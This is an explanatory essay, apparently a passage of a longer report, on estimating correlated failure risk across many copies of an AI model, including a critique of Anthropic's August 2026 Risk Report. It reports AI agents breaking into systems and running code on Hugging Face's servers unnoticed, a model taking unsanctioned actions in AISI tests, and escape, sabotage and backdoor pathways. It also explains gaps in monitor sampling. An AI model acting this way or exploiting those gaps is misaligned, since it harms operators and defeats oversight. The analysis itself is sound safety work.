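Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

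### How long real failures went unnoticed

The break-ins during Anthropic's misconfigured security exercises provide a partial test. According to a letter to the company from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident known at the time happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

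Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and announced three incidents on 30 July. In August, while gathering records for the evaluator METR, it found transcripts that the search had missed and a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

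Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, more than the "at least twice" that the April argument requires, and none of the models tried to hide what it was doing. Yet Anthropic did not notice any of these runs for months. The incidents do not directly refute the April argument, which concerned work inside Anthropic rather than exercises built by an outside partner. But they show that repetition does little to help detection when nobody is checking where the behavior occurs.

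The first three incidents involved six of about 141,000 runs. An auditor who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six. The open route to the internet was much easier to find, because it affected far more runs than the attacks did. Checking for the shared cause can therefore reveal a danger before many copies, or even any, have acted on it.

Another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search for incidents, and it found three within a week of starting to look. Casar's office objects that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes practices it has since adopted for such exercises. These exercises encourage persistence, and evaluators run them many thousands of times, so a shared disposition is likely to appear repeatedly.

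OpenAI had far less time. The message board described earlier started on the evening of 8 July, and the breakthrough that drew hundreds of agents into the attack came early on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues report that agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers by that afternoon. Many agents stopped early on 12 July, and activity on the board fell sharply late on 13 July.

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July came ten days after the breakthrough, so the company took at most ten days to notice. A daily review of the board could have caught two days of preparation, including the login credentials that one agent posted, but it would probably have come too late to stop the rush on 11 July. The agents were not very discreet. A reviewer with a 1-in-1,000 chance of recognizing a problem from each message would have had a 70% chance of noticing one from the 1,188 messages of the first three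 hours.

### When the first failure can't be undone

A wrong refund can be reversed, so an operator can tolerate the first few and learn from them. But if a copy publishes the model's weights on the internet, the damage can't be undone. Monitoring that only reviews past actions can't prevent that first loss, even if it is certain to detect it.

Safeguards that block actions beforehand can help, but repeated attempts then add danger as well as evidence. Suppose a safeguard stops 90% of attempts and alerts the staff each time. If the staff shut down every copy before a second attempt, the chance of irreversible harm is 10%. If ten copies make separate attempts before the shutdown, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If the harm were reversible, the same ten attempts would make detection almost certain and do only modest damage.

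Anthropic addressed irreversible threats separately in August, under Claim 5.3. It considered the most likely routes to be a model copying its own weights out of the company or running persistently inside it without authorization, and it expected to prevent catastrophe in either case. Mowshowitz is unconvinced, especially about escaped weights, and sees no reason to assume that an escape by Anthropic's strongest internal model would not be quite bad. If a copy did escape, correcting the copies Anthropic still controlled would not change it.

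## What a defensible total estimate has to model

If the first failure can't be undone, an operator has to estimate the risk before seeing any failures. To do this defensibly, the operator lists the dispositions the AI model might have, estimates how many copies would fail under each, and then combines the results. This is the mixture model with named dispositions in place of the single unknown failure rate, so it can also account for triggers, contact between copies and safeguards.

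### Building the estimate in layers

The analyst first names the harm, the period and the number of failing copies, k, at which the harm occurs. In the earlier example of staff who can reverse up to 99 bad payments a day, k is 100.

The estimate next needs a list of states the model could be in. Each state, s, describes the model's dispositions in enough detail to predict roughly what the copies would do. The simplest useful list has three states: the model has no relevant bad disposition, it has one that needs a trigger, or it has one that affects nearly all of its work. The states must not overlap, and their probabilities must add up to 1.

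Some dispositions do nothing until a shared event occurs. The analyst therefore also lists events, t, that could affect many copies at once, such as a bad update or a message that reaches every customer of one software tool. "No event" is on the list too. For each combination of state and event, the analyst estimates the chance that at least k copies fail, and then u, the chance that safeguards do not prevent the harm. With K as the number of copies that fail, the total is

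P(harm) = Σ_s P(s) × Σ_t P(t given s) × P(K ≥ k given s and t) × u(s, t)

After fixing s and t, the analyst can usually treat the remaining differences between copies as independent and use the binomial formula. If the copies read one another's work, the analyst needs a model of how failures spread instead. If the harm has no clear threshold, the analyst uses the average of the harm curve rather than the probability of reaching k.

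### Evidence for each term

Test results inform the state probabilities through Bayes' rule, but only for dispositions the tests could have brought out. A developer's experience with earlier models also helps, to the extent that the new model resembles them.

Records of traffic, outages and updates can show how often one event reaches many copies, and how many it reaches. The analyst should count causes rather than incidents. The four break-ins in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) all happened in one outside partner's misconfigured exercises, so they are better evidence of one lasting mistake than of four separate triggers.

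An analyst can replay a situation with many copies and measure the share that act. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, for example, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% range would be about 11% to 35%, and coordination between runs makes the figure even less certain. Anthropic notes that the institute ran the model without the cyber safeguards that general-release models have. The 21% is therefore the rate without those safeguards, and their effect belongs in u. An analyst who measured the rate with safeguards on and then multiplied it by u would count their effect twice.

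Developers can estimate u by planting known bad actions and counting how many their monitors catch. Mowshowitz summarizes results of this kind for Anthropic's internal monitoring, in which a second stage filters the alarms from the first. The second stage cuts false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms. He considers this probably tolerable if genuine alarms are lost at random, because repeated misbehavior would still show up, but a real problem if the losses follow a pattern.

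Sampling raises the same issue. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a random 25% of certain coding sessions in which the model might do something with real impact. If copies misbehave in eight of the sessions it samples from, the monitor has a 90% chance of reading at least one of the eight (1 − 0.75^8). If they misbehave only in work that Anthropic excludes from monitoring, it reads none of those sessions, however many copies are involved.

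### Ten thousand copies and a threshold of 100

The numbers in the following example are illustrative. An operator runs 10,000 copies of one model, and serious harm occurs if 100 or more fail in the same month. For now, the copies have no contact with one another and there are no safeguards.

| State and event | Probability | Copies that fail | Chance of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pervasive disposition; 90% of all copies act | 0.1% | about 9,000 | practically 100% |
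| Trigger-dependent disposition; a trigger reaches 500 copies and half of them act | 1% × 20% = 0.2% | about 250 | practically 100% |
| Trigger-dependent disposition, but no trigger | 1% × 80% = 0.8% | about 1 | practically zero |
| Neither disposition | 98.9% | about 1 | practically zero |

Random slips, at a rate of 1 in 10,000, account for the single failure in the last two rows. The probability that they alone would cause 100 failures is about 10^-159, which is too small to affect the total of 0.1% + 0.2% = 0.3%.

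To compare this with the independent calculation, the analyst needs the marginal failure probability. The pervasive disposition adds 9 failures to the monthly average (0.1% of 9,000), the trigger-dependent one adds 0.5 and slips add 1, for a total of 10.5 expected failures among 10,000 copies. The marginal probability is therefore about 1 in 1,000. If the copies failed independently at that rate, the chance of 100 or more failures would be roughly 10^-60.

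Ranking the dangers by their effect on the average failure rate would also mislead the operator. The trigger-dependent disposition accounts for only 5% of the expected failures but two thirds of the chance of mass failure, while the pervasive disposition accounts for 86% of the expected failures and one third of the chance of mass failure.

### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one input at a time, by a factor of ten where possible, and leaves the others alone.

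| Input | Original value | Lower value and total | Higher value and total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the trigger-dependent disposition | 1% | 0.1%: total 0.12% | 10%: total 2.1% |
| Chance that a trigger arrives | 20% | 2%: total 0.12% | 100%: total 1.1% |
| Chance of the pervasive disposition | 0.1% | 0.01%: total 0.21% | 1%: total 1.2% |
| Copies that the trigger reaches | 500 | 50: total 0.1% | 5,000: total 0.3% |
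| Share of those copies that act | 50% | 5%: total 0.1% | 100%: total 0.3% |
| Share that act under the pervasive disposition | 90% | 9%: total 0.3% | 100%: total 0.3% |
| Rate of random slips | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000: total 0.3% | 1 in 1,000: total 0.3% |

The result depends mostly on the state and trigger probabilities. The number of copies that a trigger reaches, and the share that act, matter only when the expected number of failures is near the threshold of 100. A trigger that reaches 250 copies instead of 500 is still almost certain to cause 100 failures, but one that reaches 150 almost never does. The rate of slips, which is the easiest input to measure, has no visible effect until it approaches 1 in 100. At that rate, slips alone would cause harm in about half of all months.

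Changing the threshold can matter as much as changing a probability. If harm requires 300 failures, the triggered group is too small to cause it, and the total estimate falls to 0.1%.

The dispositions stay the same from month to month, and only the trigger gets new chances to arrive. A trigger with a 20% monthly chance has a 93% chance of arriving at least once in a year, so the yearly total is 0.1% + 0.93%, or about 1%. Treating the 0.3% monthly risk as independent each month would give about 3.5%.

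Contact between copies could outweigh everything in the table. Suppose each failing copy causes another 1.5 copies to fail on average. Under the earlier model of spread, one slip then has a 58% chance of starting a large outbreak. If we expect one slip per month, the chance of an outbreak in a given month is about 44%. A 1% chance that a change to the copies' shared tools makes failures spread this easily would therefore add about 0.44 percentage points to the monthly risk, which is more than the original total.

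The estimate needs a separate safeguard success rate for each state. Suppose an operator finds that safeguards stop 99% of ordinary slips and applies that rate to every state, which lowers the estimated total from 0.3% to 0.003%. If the safeguards prevent harm in 90% of triggered cases but only half of pervasive ones, perhaps because copies of the same model review the records, the total is 0.02% + 0.05% = 0.07%, about 23 times the operator's figure.

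### Why one correlation number is not enough

Pairwise correlation alone cannot replace the list of states because, as noted earlier, it does not determine the chance of mass failure. An analyst who uses it also has to choose a model of how the copies fail together, and that choice can change the estimated chance of mass failure by a factor of thousands.

One popular choice is a copula, which is a formula that joins separate probabilities into a joint one. The Gaussian copula gives each copy a hidden score,

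score = √a × Z + √(1 − a) × ε

where Z is a random draw from a bell curve that all copies share, ε is a separate draw for each copy, and a is the correlation between two copies' scores. A copy fails if its score is below a cutoff, c, which the analyst sets so that the marginal probability comes out right. For a given Z, the copies fail independently at the rate

θ(Z) = Φ((c − √a × Z) / √(1 − a))

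where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from the bell curve is below x. The failure rate therefore rises smoothly as Z falls.

In a common-shock model, by contrast, the rate jumps when a shock occurs. The table compares the two models for 10,000 copies, with a marginal probability of 1 in 1,000 and a pairwise correlation of 0.01 in every row. The Gaussian copula gives that correlation when *a* is about 0.26.

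| Model | 100 or more fail | 5,000 or more fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | about 1.7% | about 6 × 10^-10 |
| Shock that makes a tenth of the copies fail | about 0.1% | practically zero |
| Shock that makes every copy fail | about 0.001% | about 0.001% |

At a threshold of 100, the Gaussian copula gives a risk estimate 1,700 times as high as the model with a shock that hits every copy. At a threshold of 5,000, the copula's estimate is about 16,000 times lower than the shock model's. The copula spreads the dependence over many moderately bad months, while the shock model concentrates it in a few disastrous ones.

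Under the Gaussian copula, half of the copies fail only if Z is about six standard deviations below average. More generally, if a is below 1, the chance that a second copy fails given that the first has failed shrinks toward zero as individual failures become rarer. So the copula makes copies look almost independent in extreme cases, where a shared disposition would matter most. Under a common shock, the chance of a second failure given a first depends on what share of the failures the shock causes, and it need not shrink as failures become rarer.

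The Gaussian copula probably suits ordinary mistakes better, since tasks can be a little harder or easier from one month to the next. A hidden disposition that a trigger either does or does not bring out looks more like a shock. An analyst who fits a copula to ordinary mistakes and then uses it to estimate deliberate harm is likely to misjudge both how often many copies fail together and how many fail each time.

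### Pooled mortgages before 2008

The same choice was costly in the market for pooled mortgages. In 2000 the quantitative analyst David Li proposed using the Gaussian copula to model defaults. Banks and rating agencies widely used versions of it for pools of debt, often with a single correlation for all pairs of loans or for broad groups.

Suppose each loan in a large pool has a 5% chance of default, and a senior claim on the pool loses money if more than 30% of the loans default. There is a 2% chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, in which case 40% of borrowers default. Otherwise about 4.3% do, so the senior claim has a 2% chance of losing money. The pairwise correlation between defaults is about 0.05. A Gaussian copula with the same default rate and correlation gives a chance of only about 0.3%, roughly a sixth of the true value.

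Traders in the related market for pooled company debt could see that something was wrong with the model, because they had to use a different correlation for each claim on the same pool to match the prices investors paid. All the claims depended on the same loans, so if the model had been right, one correlation would have fitted them all.

US house prices then fell by about a quarter from their peak, and defaults rose across regions that had seemed fairly separate. The copula was only partly to blame, because lenders had also relaxed their standards and analysts had estimated default rates mostly from years in which house prices rose. The formula could have predicted large losses on senior claims if analysts had used a high enough correlation, but data from good years gave them little reason to do so. An operator who estimates the correlation between copies from months without a trigger would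 have the same problem.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Instead of choosing a model, the analyst can ask what the marginal probabilities allow. If m components succeed with probabilities p_1 to p_m, the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds are

max(0, p_1 + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest p_i

The upper bound holds because the components can't all succeed more often than the least reliable one does. The lower bound is the earlier N × p limit in another form, and it is reached when no two components ever fail at the same time. Both extremes can occur, so tightening the bounds requires more information.

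Three agents that each succeed 60% of the time could all succeed at once anywhere from 0% to 60% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that, for m agents, the lower bound is zero whenever average reliability is at or below 1 − 1/m. For 10,000 copies, the lower bound is zero unless average reliability exceeds 99.99%.

Similar reasoning limits the chance of mass failure. In the illustration with 10.5 expected failures a month, 100 or more could occur in at most 10.5% of months, because a higher frequency would push the average above 10.5. The lower limit is zero. Both the independent estimate of 10^-60 and the layered estimate of 0.3% fall within these limits, so the operator can't tell from the limits alone whether to worry.

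The upper limit becomes more useful as the threshold rises. If harm requires 5,000 failures, the limit is 10.5/5,000, or 0.21%, which is about twice the layered estimate of 0.1%. An operator who trusts the marginal probability and can tolerate a 0.21% risk does not need to model the dependence.

### What measured joint failures add

Measurements of how often components succeed together can narrow the range. Suppose each pair of the three agents succeeds together 46.5% of the time. Agent A succeeds 60% of the time, so A succeeds while B fails 13.5% of the time, and the same is true for A and C. At worst, B and C fail on different occasions, and all three agents succeed 60 − 13.5 − 13.5 = 33% of the time. At best, B and C fail on the same occasions, and all three succeed 46.5% of the time. The range narrows from 0–60% to 33–46.5%.

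Bhardwaj and colleagues generalize this with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing or minimizing a quantity under constraints. The program assigns a probability to every possible pattern of success and failure so that complete success is as rare as the measurements allow. To allow for sampling error, they replace each measured rate with a confidence interval. The resulting lower bound is valid for any form of dependence, provided that the missions are independent draws from one fixed mix.

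In data from a four-stage system, this method used the success rates of single stages and pairs of stages to show that the system's reliability was at least 24.6%. Adding the success rates for groups of three stages raised that minimum to 41.2% and shrank the range of possible values by 85.7%. If an operator can run the whole system from end to end, it is simpler still to count how often all the stages succeed in the same run.

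With 10,000 copies there are 2^10,000 patterns of success and failure, far too many for such a program. If the copies are interchangeable, though, only the number that fail matters, which leaves 10,001 cases. Getting the data is harder, because there may be no joint failures to measure for a disposition that one model in a thousand has, or a trigger that arrives once in several years. Bhardwaj and colleagues also limit each guarantee to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents that produced it, so it would not cover a new trigger that changes the mix of tasks or an update that changes the model.

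### How a fitted model can get worse with more data

Bhardwaj and colleagues show how filling the remaining gap with a fitted model, such as a Gaussian copula that matches the measured pairs, can give a wrong estimate even when every measurement is accurate.

The three agents' individual and pairwise rates fit at least two patterns of joint outcomes. In the pattern the copula produces, all three succeed 39.2% of the time. In the second, all three succeed 33.0% of the time, all three fail 26.5% of the time, and exactly one fails the rest of the time.

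Suppose the second pattern is correct. The analyst estimates 39.2% and subtracts a safety margin for sampling error. That margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of missions, n, grows, but the 6.2-point error in the model stays the same. The table is based on an assumed margin about as large as a direct count of successes would need.

| Missions | Safety margin | Reported lower bound | True reliability |
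|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0 points | 31.2% | 33.0% |
| 1,000 | 2.5 points | 36.7% | 33.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 38.4% | 33.0% |

With 100 missions, the margin happens to be wide enough to cover the error, but with 1,000 it is too narrow, and the analyst becomes more confident in a bound that is too high, as expected from the earlier proof. If the fitted model understated the true reliability, the bound would only be too cautious.

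Bhardwaj and colleagues still find the copula useful as a diagnostic. A large gap between its estimate and the guaranteed minimum suggests that measuring larger groups would help.

### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 attempts a layered estimate of misalignment risk for Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. The risk is the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned behavior after safeguards, through eight named pathways. These include sabotaging safety research, planting backdoors in code, poisoning the training data of future models and escaping from the company's control.

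Anthropic divides this risk into three kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it probably exists. Otherwise it is unknown, and either pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, meaning that testers could plausibly have missed it because it needs narrower conditions. For each kind,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of harm that safeguards do not prevent

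The risk is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic supports it with claims in words rather than numbers.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely to mitigate catastrophic harm |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely to mitigate it |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely to mitigate it |

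The division has the right general shape because it separates the model's states before combining them and accounts for safeguards in each. It also includes flaws the developer already knows about, which have a probability close to 1 and might be missing from a list of hypothetical dispositions. But a single harm term has to cover how many copies a trigger reaches, how many act and whether they influence one another, so it can grow while the model's dispositions stay the same. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that staff use Model 2 heavily, and more use means a trigger can reach more copies.

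Mowshowitz accepts the division as an accounting identity but doubts its value, because nobody knows how to measure the terms. He also questions the line between pervasive and context-dependent misalignment. The context might be "confident that this is not a test" or "able to gain a lot by acting". A model that is misaligned only under one of these conditions would count as context-dependent, yet it could do harm in the cases that matter most. To estimate mass failure, it would be more useful to know what share of real work meets the condition, and how suddenly that share can rise, than whether the condition is narrow.

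His strongest objection concerns safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so Anthropic's picture of its models must be badly wrong. He therefore rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent the harm.

Much of Anthropic's argument depends on its Claim 1, that models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. The probability of unknown pervasive misalignment and the share of harm that safeguards miss are both conditional on this claim. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, misalignment has a probability of 0.1% and safeguards miss 20% of the harm. If it is false, misalignment has a probability of 2% and safeguards miss 90%.

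- The average probability of misalignment is 0.29% and the average share missed is 27%, so their product is about 0.08%.
- Calculating the product for each case first, and then averaging, gives about 0.2%.

The second figure is correct. The terms are correlated because one mistaken belief would both make misalignment more likely and weaken safeguards. Multiplying is valid only if the analyst estimates the share missed assuming the misalignment exists. In this example that share is 68%. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

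Mowshowitz also disputes the list of pathways, because it requires misaligned intent and leaves out honest mistakes and harm incidental to some other aim. In his view, most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face was incidental harm. He argues that having an answer to eight dangers is weak evidence about a ninth, because Anthropic had thought about those eight in particular.

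Verbal ratings also make the total imprecise. If "very unlikely" could mean anything from 0.01% to 1%, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" could mean that 20% to 50% of the harm remains, their product can vary by a factor of 250. Anthropic concluded that its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low", but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic separately rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He would be inclined to call the overall risk "medium", though he knows of no strict definition of any of these terms.

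### Are the state probabilities only judgment?

The 1% and 0.1% in the illustration are largely opinions, and so is the 0.3% derived from them. But the independent calculation also depends on an opinion about the same states. It assigns zero probability to any unknown shared disposition, which few people would defend if they had to state it explicitly.

Ranges show how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose the analyst thinks each of the two state probabilities could be up to ten times lower or higher, with every factor in between equally plausible. The total then ranges from 0.03% to 3% and averages about 0.6%, twice the original answer, because the high values add more than the low ones take away. Reporting only the middle of each range would therefore understate the risk.

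Whether a range this wide is a problem depends on the decision. If the operator would accept any risk below 5%, the whole range is acceptable. If the limit is 1%, the answer depends on the state probabilities. The sensitivity table shows that more tests for triggers could change the decision, but a more precise rate of random slips would not.

Outside reviewers can challenge these judgments only as far as they can see the evidence behind them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review for METR as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. This suggests that independence from the developer is easier to arrange than access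 to the data.

Widening the range around an estimate does not make up for a state missing from the model. In August Anthropic retroactively changed a February rating from "very low" to "low", this time for chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had been off for those chats for eleven months. If nobody had considered that the filters might be off, a wider range around the February estimate would have helped only by luck. An analyst can add a state for "something not on the list" and base its probability on past surprises, but that probability is also a judgment. If it is 0.5%, and such a surprise would lead to mass failure half the time, the state adds 0.25 percentage points to the total, almost as much as everything else in the illustration combined.

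Some measures are worth taking even if the experts never agree on the probabilities. Suppose the operator separates its systems and sends out updates in stages, so that no single event can reach more than 90 copies before staff have time to respond. Even if all 90 fail, the total number of failures almost certainly stays below 100. This removes the trigger's contribution, whether the chance of the disposition is 0.1% or 10%. It doesn't reduce the risk from a pervasive disposition, which needs no trigger.
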